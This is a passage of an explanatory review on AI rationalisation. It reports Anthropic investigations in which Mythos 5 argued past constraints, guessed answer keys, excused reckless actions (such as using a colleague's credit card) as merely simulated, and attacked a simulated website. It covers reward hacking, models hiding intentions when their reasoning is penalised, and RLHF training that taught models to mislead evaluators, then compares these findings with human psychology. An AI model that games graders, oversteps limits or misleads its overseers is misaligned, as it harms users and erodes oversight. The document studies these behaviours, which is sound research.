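| Claude Mythos Preview | 1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 | 1.6 |

The two newest models did best, but the improvement wasn't steady, since Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview. Opus 5's mean score also fell during its reinforcement learning, from 4.4 early on to 1.9 halfway through and 1.7 near the end.

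Some of the gap between models may come from how Anthropic chose the scenarios. When scenarios are chosen because certain models did badly on them, models that weren't used in the selection will tend to look better by comparison. The scores are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. Mythos 5 scored slightly better than Opus 4.8, but was about twice as likely to do severe harm in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise.

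Anthropic then searched the training itself with a classifier, which flagged attempts in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and violated it.

| Model | Early in training | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
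| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

These were mild cases compared with the incidents. In 42% of those from Mythos 5, the model argued in effect that the tests wouldn't catch the violation. In 15.5% it guessed what was in the answer key. In one of these it concluded that the answer was 7 but gave 6, because it thought 6 was probably the answer in the key. Such arguments are about the grader, as one would expect from a model that has learned what earns a reward. Anthropic found that they often occurred on flawed tasks, where the software didn't enforce a rule or the model could recall the answer.

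The rates didn't rise over training, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that its training doesn't directly encourage biased reasoning. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because training can sustain biased reasoning at a rate of 2.5% without increasing it, especially if only a few kinds of task reward it. The classifier also has to detect bad arguments from the text, and Howe and Carroll's monitor became worse at this as training went on. Comparing the rewards for attempts at the same task with and without biased reasoning would be a more direct test.

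The search also found that in about 0.025% of its training attempts, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest to a mock website or program and called this acceptable because nothing was real. It relied on the same excuse in its incident. In one training attempt, it noted that using a colleague's credit card without clear permission might be financial misuse, then did so because it was in "a sandbox anyway". These attempts were concentrated in a subset of computer-use tasks, and for some of those tasks the intended solution was unavailable.

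The model was right that these environments were simulated. A model that has encountered thousands of simulations and few real systems has good reason to expect another simulation, which could explain why Mythos 5 initially believed it was in one during its incident. This explains less well why Mythos 5 kept that belief despite strong evidence against it. In the group of tasks where this excuse was most common, Mythos 5 also used it less as training went on, with the rate falling from 0.65% to 0.14%. Late in training, Opus 5 used it slightly more often (0.21%), yet did far better in the later evaluations.

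Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, but it found that its "alignment environments", training tasks that teach a model to respect limits, reduced the behaviour. One kind makes an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and rewards the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from halfway through its reinforcement learning, continued the training with more of these tasks, and compared it with the finished model.

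| Version of Mythos 5 | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway through training | 6 | 5.2 |
| Finished model | 4 | 4.1 |
| Continued with more alignment environments | 2 | 2.8 |

Scores fell either way, but they fell about twice as far with the added tasks. This is the best causal evidence in the investigation because both versions were trained from the same copy, though there was only one training run of each kind. The added tasks also resemble the test scenarios, where a model often can't succeed within the rules, so the model may have learned to give up on impossible tasks without learning to weigh evidence more fairly. That could be nearly as useful for preventing incidents, because a model that can earn its reward by stopping has less need to justify continuing. The research model behaved much better when its incident was replayed with an approved way to quit.

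Anthropic had deliberately left such tasks out of Mythos 5. It trained one version with an early set of them, and another without them but with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. The first version seemed like it might be lazier, and employees found the second much more usable. The second did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

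Another experiment supports the suspicion that flawed rewards do harm. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on tasks that encourage reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. This variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models attacked it. The result is about the model's actions, not its reasoning, but it shows that habits learned from badly designed tasks can spread to much more serious behaviour.

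### Rewarding an honest admission

Rewarding honest reasoning directly can backfire. Howe and Carroll note, from earlier work by Baker and colleagues, that a model penalised for what its chain of thought contains can learn to hide its intentions and keep the bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this by leaving the chain of thought alone and asking the model, after it has answered, to write a separate "confession" about whether it followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer.

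Suppose a model passes a programming test by writing code that recognises the test cases. If it would lose the reward for passing by admitting this, training would discourage it from doing so. With separate rewards, the model keeps the reward for passing and earns another for admitting how it passed. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 this way and tested it on tasks outside its training. When it had lied or cut corners in its answer, it often confessed, and training made the confessions modestly more honest.

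The same separation limits what confessions can change. The confession reward doesn't penalise cheating, so it gives the model no reason to stop, and someone still has to read the report and act on it. Rationalisation is also harder to handle than plain cheating, because a model that has reasoned that a rule didn't apply may report that it followed every rule. The judge can mark that report as dishonest only if it recognises the flaw in the model's reasoning, and a weak judge might reward the report.

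Models with no known training of this kind can also call reasoning biased and still act on it. Anthropic asked its newer models, at points just after the decisive steps in the incident transcripts, whether the reasoning was biased. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 said yes in nearly every case. They were judging other models' reasoning, which may be easier to criticise. But when Opus 5 continued the research model's transcript, it almost always went ahead.

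## Comparison with human motivated reasoning

People also give false reasons for what they do and read evidence in their own favour. Researchers who study AI models have borrowed terms, experiments and some explanations from psychology. The explanations need the most care, because psychologists still disagree about how much people's wishes distort their reasoning.

### Reasons for choices that something else caused

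Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings and explain their choice. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

Forgetting can't explain all such errors. In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The pairs were chosen to prompt particular answers, such as Tide, and they doubled the frequency of those answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

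Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and that people asked for a reason name whatever seems a plausible cause. The best support for this is an experiment in which students read a scene from a John Updike novel, some with and some without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage didn't measurably change the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read the passage predicted almost the same effect, so an outsider could have guessed most of what the readers said about their own reactions.

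Turpin and colleagues' early hint experiments, in which models never mentioned the predictable position of the right answers, resemble the stocking study. The human evidence is weaker in one respect, because a psychologist can't test the same student again without the word-pair cue, as a researcher can with a model. If 10% of students name Tide without the cue and 20% with it, about half of those who named it after the cue would have done so anyway, and "my mother uses Tide" may be a true explanation for them. Nisbett and Wilson say that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often everyday explanations are false.

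Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving reasons for choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some rounds, they handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain the choice. In three of the 15 rounds, they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and no more than 26% by any measure. Their reasons for the swapped faces were as confident, detailed and emotional as their reasons for faces they had really chosen. Some cited features that only the swapped face had. Others described the face they had originally chosen, mentioning a smile, for example, when the face in the photograph they now held was solemn.

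Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness, and Ou compares it to models that defended requests nobody had made. But the human participants were looking at false evidence, while Ou's models had the true request in their context and a false one in their activations.

### Reading mixed evidence

The classic study of biased reading is by Lord, Ross and Lepper, who in 1979 gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. Guess and Coppock (2020) set out the original results alongside a replication of their own. Each side rated the study that agreed with it as better conducted and more convincing. The participants also reported how each study had changed their support for the death penalty, on a scale from −8 to 8:

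| What they had read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the study that found deterrence | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Result of the study that found none | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Details and criticisms of the study that found deterrence | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Details and criticisms of the study that found none | +0.7 | −0.8 |

Both sides reported moving in the direction of the evidence when they had read only the results. Once they had also read the details and criticisms, they reported moving towards the side they already favoured, whichever study they had just read. The criticisms seem to have given them reasons to dismiss the unwelcome study. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people examined arguments against their beliefs for longer, searched harder for refutations and then judged those arguments to be weaker. This process could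 produce the shift towards the side people already favoured.

Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people and got much the same ratings, although the early movement towards unwelcome results didn't recur. However, they dispute what the ratings show. The original experiment had no control condition, since everyone read both studies. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. The original study had also asked people how much their attitudes had changed, instead of measuring them before and after. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes directly has found that mixed evidence drives the two sides apart. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), did find people who became more extreme, but not many.

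The Martingale Score (He et al.) compares a judge's estimates before and after each step, whereas the famous human study relied on self-reports. In that respect, the evidence that models entrench their beliefs is based on a better measurement.

### A wish or a prior belief

Marking down an unwelcome study isn't always a bias. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and she thinks that a study is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound study gives the right answer 90% of the time and a worthless one 50% of the time. The study she reads finds no deterrence. By her beliefs, a sound study had only an 18% chance of finding this (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), while a worthless one had a 50% chance. The probability that the study is sound should therefore fall to

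0.18 / (0.18 + 0.50) ≈ 26%

A man who is only 10% sure of deterrence would make the same calculation with 82% in place of 18%, and his probability that the study is sound should rise to 62%. He and the woman disagree about the study's quality, though neither has let a wish affect the result. Her confidence in deterrence should still fall from 90% to about 79%. Guess and Coppock found this combination, in which people rate a study as poor but move towards its conclusion. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that even people whose views move apart after reading the same evidence may be evaluating it without bias.

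*Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) makes a similar objection to much of the political research. A typical experiment gives Democrats and Republicans the same evidence and treats any difference in their reactions as the effect of party loyalty. But the two groups also start with different beliefs about the facts, which could produce the difference even if loyalty had no effect. To isolate the effect of a motive, a researcher has to change what people want without changing what they believe, and few designs do this.

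Ziva Kunda's *The case for motivated reasoning* records that critics in the 1970s made the same objection, reinterpreting all the evidence for motivated reasoning this way. Kunda answered by specifying how a goal could affect reasoning. On her account, a person who wants to believe that she will do well at university searches her memory for successes more than for failures, and builds a theory of why her personality suits academic work. She doesn't notice that the search was one-sided, or that she could have justified the opposite conclusion. If she can't find a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, she gives up the conclusion even if she still wants to believe it.

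Kunda contrasts such goals with the goal of being accurate. People who expect to justify their judgements to others think more carefully and are less prone to several common biases. But in experiments by Philip Tetlock, this happened only when people knew they would have to justify their judgements before they saw the information. Telling them afterwards, just before they gave their judgement, had no effect. Similarly, Anthropic's warning to Mythos 5 before the attack worked much better than extra evidence given during it. The resemblance is suggestive, but Tetlock's participants had only taken in some information, while Mythos 5 had already begun to act.

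### Corrections that backfire and plans that fail

Wood and Porter (2019) found in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* that corrections generally moved people towards the facts, even on issues that divide the parties. They tested 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and seldom found that a correction strengthened the false belief. The popular idea that corrections have this effect owes much to an earlier study, *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010), in which conservatives who read a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became more convinced that the weapons had existed. Given the later results, a model that becomes more certain after a correction isn't reproducing a well-established human habit. Chat models often make the opposite mistake and give up right answers too easily.

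Escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing plan because they have already started it, seems closer to what the security agents did. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play a manager investing in a company. They invested most in the previously chosen option when they had made the first decision themselves and it had turned out badly. Staw explained this as an attempt to justify the earlier choice. This well-known finding has had limited support from replications. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a register of replications, lists two later attempts, one with mixed results and one that failed.

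Staw's crucial comparison was between people who had made the first decision and people who had inherited it. Kumaran and colleagues made a similar comparison with Gemma. The model was more confident in its earlier answer when that answer was visible, but this effect disappeared when the researchers told it that another model had given the answer. This shows that authorship affects the model's confidence, but not that the model is protecting its reputation. Its own past answer is some evidence of what it would conclude again, and it may simply give that evidence too much weight.

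### Models in the human experiments

Some researchers have tested models with the experiments psychologists use to study motivated reasoning in people. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) told eight models to answer as one of eight personas, defined by political or social attributes. The models then judged whether headlines were true and interpreted numerical evidence. With a persona, the models' ability to tell true headlines from false ones fell by up to 9%.

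The larger effect was on evidence about gun control. Tests of this kind typically use a small table of results in which the obvious reading is wrong. Suppose crime fell in 150 of 200 cities that banned carrying guns in public, and in 85 of 100 cities that didn't. The ban seems to work because 150 is the larger number, but crime fell in a larger share of the cities without a ban (85%, against 75%). A reader who likes the obvious answer may accept it without working out the proportions, while one who dislikes it has a reason to check. Models with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to interpret the evidence correctly when the right answer suited the persona's politics. This is a relative increase, as from 50% to 95%, and the largest that Dash and colleagues found. Prompts meant to remove the bias were largely ineffective.

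These models had been told to adopt a persona. A model that plays a committed conservative well will make the mistakes it predicts a committed conservative would make, just as an actor can play a bigot without being one. Personas can also reduce accuracy when the persona has no stake in the answer. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) found that models' accuracy on reasoning questions was 33% lower on average when they answered as a physically disabled person rather than an able-bodied one, because they made stereotyped assumptions about the persona. A general impairment like this could explain the lower accuracy on headlines, but not why the gun-control errors depended on which side the answer favoured. Imitation of partisans can explain that pattern.

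Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, left the personas out. They gave ten models the materials from four political experiments that had originally involved 8,558 people. In one, some participants learned in advance that they would have to justify their party affiliation, which made them agree more with their party's position on an energy law. Pate and colleagues calculated each model's average response in every condition and compared the pattern with the human one by a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two patterns rank the conditions identically and 0 if they are unrelated. Only three models answered often enough for a comparison in all four studies:

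| Model | Energy law | Fracking and nanotubes | Oil drilling and immigration | Taxes and education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.53 | 0.50 | −0.26 | 0.19 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

No model matched people closely across the studies. Where participants had also rated the arguments for and against a policy, their opinions correlated strongly with those ratings (0.79 and 0.90). The models' opinions were less consistent with their own ratings, with correlations from 0.19 to 0.77.

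This is good evidence that such models are poor substitutes for survey respondents, but weaker evidence that they reason without bias. A request to justify one's party affiliation can hardly activate a loyalty in a model that has no party. A model could also be biased in ways that people aren't, which a low correlation with human results wouldn't reveal. Most of the ten models were small or old, and many declined to give opinions on divisive questions. When Pate and colleagues added demographic personas in one of the four studies, the models still failed to match people. This seems to conflict with the persona effects that Dash and colleagues found, but Pate and colleagues tested whether models reproduce the opinions of a representative sample, while Dash and colleagues tested whether a persona changes the answer to a question that has a right one.

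Another experiment concerned cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that people are thought to feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. In the standard human version, people write an essay against their own opinion. Those who are required to write it keep their opinion, while those who are led to believe they have a choice tend to shift towards the essay's position. In a variant that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people whose opinions had shifted reported that they had already held the new opinion a week earlier.

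In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then evaluate him. Its evaluation shifted towards the position it had argued, and the shift was considerably larger when the prompt appeared to let it choose which essay to write. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self, but they don't claim to know the mechanism.

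The essay was still in the context and may have influenced GPT-4o's evaluation. A model that has just written several paragraphs in praise of someone is likely to continue in the same vein, as it does after writing a false step in a proof. The effect of choice is harder to explain this way, since the essay was there in both conditions. But readers learn more about a writer's opinion from praise she chose to give than from praise written to order. A model that had learned to continue text consistently would therefore produce a more favourable evaluation after a free choice, without needing to feel any conflict. Researchers could test this by having GPT-4o predict the opinion of another writer who had, or hadn't, chosen which side to argue. If the predictions showed the same difference, explaining the result would not require a sense of self.

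### Where the comparison holds

The strongest parallel is that people and models both give fluent reasons that omit a cause of their choice. When experiments changed that cause, the explanations still seemed normal. The quality of an explanation is therefore a poor guide to its truth in both cases. Johansson and colleagues' raters found no difference in confidence or detail between explanations of real and swapped choices, and GPT-5-nano did little better at identifying Qwen's hinted answers from their text.

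People and models also often judge an argument better when it is not their own. *Why Do Humans Reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) proposes that human reasoning evolved for arguing with others. On this account, people produce weak, one-sided arguments for their own views because they can rely on someone else to find the flaws, and they are more demanding when they evaluate other people's arguments. In *Self-Correction Bench*, models corrected the same mistake more often when it appeared in a user's message than in their own reply. Similarly, fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of its evidence as real.

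Rationalisation probably has different causes in people and models. Mercier and Sperber's explanation depends on what an individual gains by persuading others. A fresh copy of a model differs from the original only in what it has read, so its better judgement must come from not having the original's context. The practical lesson is still similar, because people reason better in groups whose members criticise one another than they do alone, and a model's work is best checked by something that hasn't read the model's argument for it.

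Rationalisation may also be useful in both people and models. *Rationalization Is Rational* (Cushman, 2020) points out that habits, instincts and social norms guide much of what people do, and often contain good information that nobody has put into words. A person who invents a reason for a habit, and then adopts it, may turn some of that information into a belief that she can reason with later. The invented reason is a false account of why she acted, but it can be useful for her next decision. Zelikman and colleagues' training method is similar, in that GPT-J learned from arguments it had made up for answers it already had, and became better at new questions. In ordinary use, a model can't benefit in this way beyond the current conversation, because it doesn't retain the invented reason afterwards.

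### Where the evidence runs out

Theories of human motivated reasoning usually explain why people want to reach a conclusion. Common reasons are self-esteem, as when a student wants to think she will succeed, and loyalty to a group. *Ideology, Motivated Reasoning, and Cognitive Reflection* proposes that people form political beliefs that mark them as members of a group they depend on. In that study, the participants who scored highest on a test of reflective thinking showed the most political bias, so the bias didn't come from a lack of thought. A person who drops such a belief may lose friends, whereas a model loses nothing comparable when it drops an answer. No experiment has shown that models reason to protect their self-esteem.

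Sycophancy is the closest thing in AI models to partisan loyalty, because the model takes the user's side. But this usually lasts only as long as the conversation. The same model will agree with the user's opponent if the opponent asks next, which a loyal partisan wouldn't do.

There is also no good evidence that models feel discomfort. Lehr and colleagues measured what GPT-4o wrote about Putin, and a shift in its writing doesn't establish that it felt anything. Even in people, the link between discomfort and behaviour is hard to observe. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which volunteers were given either a good or a poor reason to agree to a second round of electric shocks. Those given the poor reason learned faster and had weaker physical responses to the shocks, as if they had persuaded themselves that the shocks weren't so bad, but they didn't report significantly less pain.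 If people can fail to report a change that shows in their bodies, a model's written statement that it does or doesn't feel a conflict is weak evidence.

Kunda defines a motive as any wish, desire or preference about the outcome of reasoning, and leaves open how the mind represents it. Her definition can therefore be applied to a model without settling how the model might represent a motive. The question is whether the model's reasoning consistently favours a particular outcome, by different routes, and stops doing so when the outcome is no longer at stake.

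Most hint experiments don't meet that standard. The hint points to a random option and the model argues for it, so the model has no preference for a particular answer and at most a general tendency to follow hints. Howe and Carroll's experiment comes closer, because they trained copies of one model towards opposite recommendations, and each copy interpreted the same kinds of principles to favour its own. The strongest case among agents is Anthropic's research model, which searched for targets it could call simulated when it had no approved way to end the task, but usually stopped once it had one. The exit changed what the model could gain from its argument without changing the evidence about the internet, as Tappin and colleagues would require. However, the model may also have learned from the instructions about the exit that stopping was acceptable, so the exit may have provided information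 as well as an incentive.

### Imitation, momentum and learned goals

If models don't share the human reasons for wanting a conclusion, their behaviour needs another explanation, and one candidate is imitation. Models learn from text in which people justify themselves and seldom mention trivial influences on their choices. If Nisbett and Wilson are right that human explanations are mostly plausible guesses about causes, a model trained on them learns to make plausible guesses too. Imitation explains the persona study well, but it is a weaker explanation for models that don't resemble people when no persona is assigned. Models also don't have a very accurate picture of the human motives they would be imitating. *MotiveBench* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 600 questions about what people in everyday situations would want or do, and even the best model fell short of human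 answers. The models portrayed people as too rational and too idealistic, and had particular trouble with love and belonging.

Self-conditioning requires only that a model continue its own text consistently, not that it learn bias from human examples. It explains why errors persist, why a fresh copy of the model often does better, and probably much of GPT-4o's change in attitude toward Putin. But it doesn't explain why a model takes a particular course in the first place. Mythos 5, for example, dismissed its early doubts about the internet before it had published anything, and all its excuses allowed it to continue.

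Goals learned from rewards can explain the direction of a model's bias. If they do, its arguments should lean towards whatever training rewarded, as Howe and Carroll found, and different rewards should reduce the bias, as happened when Anthropic added alignment environments to Mythos 5's training. There is less evidence for this explanation in models trained normally, where Anthropic found no single cause.

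These explanations can all be true of the same run. A model may lean towards finishing its task because of a reward, learn its style of excuse from human writing, and then keep using the excuse for a thousand actions because of its own earlier text. Researchers could measure how much comes from imitation by giving the human experiments to models that have had only pretraining and comparing them with the same models after reinforcement learning. Pate and colleagues don't provide that comparison, because their "base" models are finished chat models without a persona.

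## How persuasive justifications affect the people who read them

A bad justification does most harm when someone relies on it instead of checking the answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, explains each answer, and gets 80 right. Its user has time to check 20 answers. If the wrong answers come with visibly weak explanations, she can find all 20 mistakes. If every explanation looks equally good, she has to pick at random and will find about four. If the wrong answers have the better explanations, she will find even fewer.

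Readers who are short of time judge an explanation by how fluent, long or confident it is, because that takes less effort than checking it. These signs have some value when a person writes the explanation, because a detailed argument usually takes knowledge and work. A language model, however, can produce a detailed argument for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one.

### What readers can tell from an explanation

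In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge a model's answers from its explanations. Each of 301 participants saw a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each was right. The questions were either multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, or trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. Most participants didn't know enough to answer the exam questions themselves, so they had to rely on what the model wrote.

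The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing. The token probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

People also overestimated how often the models were right, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions that covered the whole range of the models' confidence, which left GPT-3.5 with an accuracy of 55% and PaLM 2 with 50%. Someone used to a more reliable model would overestimate accuracy on such a set whatever the explanations looked like. The choice of questions can't explain the low AUCs, though, because AUC depends only on whether people trusted the right answers more than the wrong ones.

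A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how much certainty they expressed. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at judging whether they were correct. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

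Participants did respond sensibly when the model expressed doubt. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model that sounds unsure when its token probabilities are low, by keeping only the cases in which its wording happened to match those probabilities. In those cases, people's estimates of whether the model was right were better calibrated and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. Their own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell you a better one. Across the exam questions, when participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

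The doubt has to come from the model's actual uncertainty, since a model can also invent reasons for doubt. GPT-3.5 was asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and it correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When prompted to sound unsure, it gave the same answer but said the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

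### Training on human approval

A model trained on people's ratings, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), could learn to produce whatever makes an answer look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models of 7 billion parameters.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One version of the training used a reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments. Another used a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two models. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes, and most people would need roughly 15 minutes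 to read its approximately 5,000 tokens.

In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write tests. A trial had shown that people rely on a few simple tests, so the training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. The evaluators didn't know which programs or arguments came from a trained model.

Training raised people's approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the answers. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers and how often they misjudged answers of any kind.

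| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before training | After training | All misjudgements, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After the training, the evaluators in the first row were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random between the two possible answers. The evaluators had not started putting in less effort. Those in the first row used the full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

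The untrained reading model's arguments often had flaws that were easy to spot. In one case it began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. After training, it argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. When asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free, the trained model argued that publishers would have more money and supported this with made-up statistics about the benefit to national economies. Even if the statistics had been real, they wouldn't have shown what publishers earn, but an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing with the answer.

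The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and its wrong programs could pass all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it failed the first test that an evaluator wrote.

These results are in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the original code that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. After correcting the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims, though they accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. The figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to the effects of ordinary training. If the bugs affected only the training,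 the experiment still shows that careful people with little time accept many wrong answers when the arguments for them are persuasive enough.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that training on human feedback made a model's language more misleading. More than 80% of the trained model's responses received a perfect rating for satisfaction, a 48% increase. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the model used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. The comparison measures misleading language, so it doesn't show how many readers that language would fool.

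Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a model's reasoning can also persuade automated reviewers, so replacing the human evaluator with a program doesn't remove the risk.

### Many claims, true or false

A model that has to argue for an assigned position is in much the same situation as one that has already settled on an answer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes such arguments convincing. The researchers had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on political issues, and measured people's agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. A change of opinion about a policy isn't necessarily a mistake, but the models' factual claims could be true or false, so the researchers used a language model to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of them. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional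 fact-checkers.

Instructing the models to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points when they were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

The instruction to supply facts also made the most persuasive models less accurate. Under this instruction, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, a conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, of which six or seven (30%) were inaccurate, compared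 with about one inaccurate claim per conversation in an average condition.

The false claims may be a side effect of producing so many claims, rather than what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. But across all conditions, the number of false claims had no clear effect on persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Accuracy does not always suffer, either, since training some models to imitate successful conversations made their claims 4.9 points more accurate and left their persuasiveness about the same.

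A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with skilled people. These included 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them in advance and could win up to £1,000. Most later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The researchers also tested an AI that was limited to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed.

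| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Effect on opinions, compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| AI with human length and speed | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

With the restrictions, the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The restrictions also changed its speed and message length, so this comparison can't show that making fewer claims reduced its persuasiveness. There is stronger evidence across all 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, where the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%.

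People were also very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A reader who feels well informed after a model's explanation may therefore have come to believe several things that aren't true.

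Most of the effect of one conversation with an AI wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later and found that the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. People who consult a model every day might keep more of what it tells them, but the study didn't test repeated conversations.

### Corrections that readers accept or miss

Models can also use facts and arguments to correct false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with a model could persuade people to reject conspiracy theories. The study followed those people for two months. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which a model persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories. The value of such conversations therefore depends on whether the model is right.

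Explanations can also help readers find errors if the flaws are visible. People tend to judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own, and the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment easily caught the untrained model when it contradicted itself. A clearly organised program made it easier for the students to find the faulty part. The risk comes from training or instructions that improve the explanation without improving the answer, because they remove flaws that the reader could have noticed.

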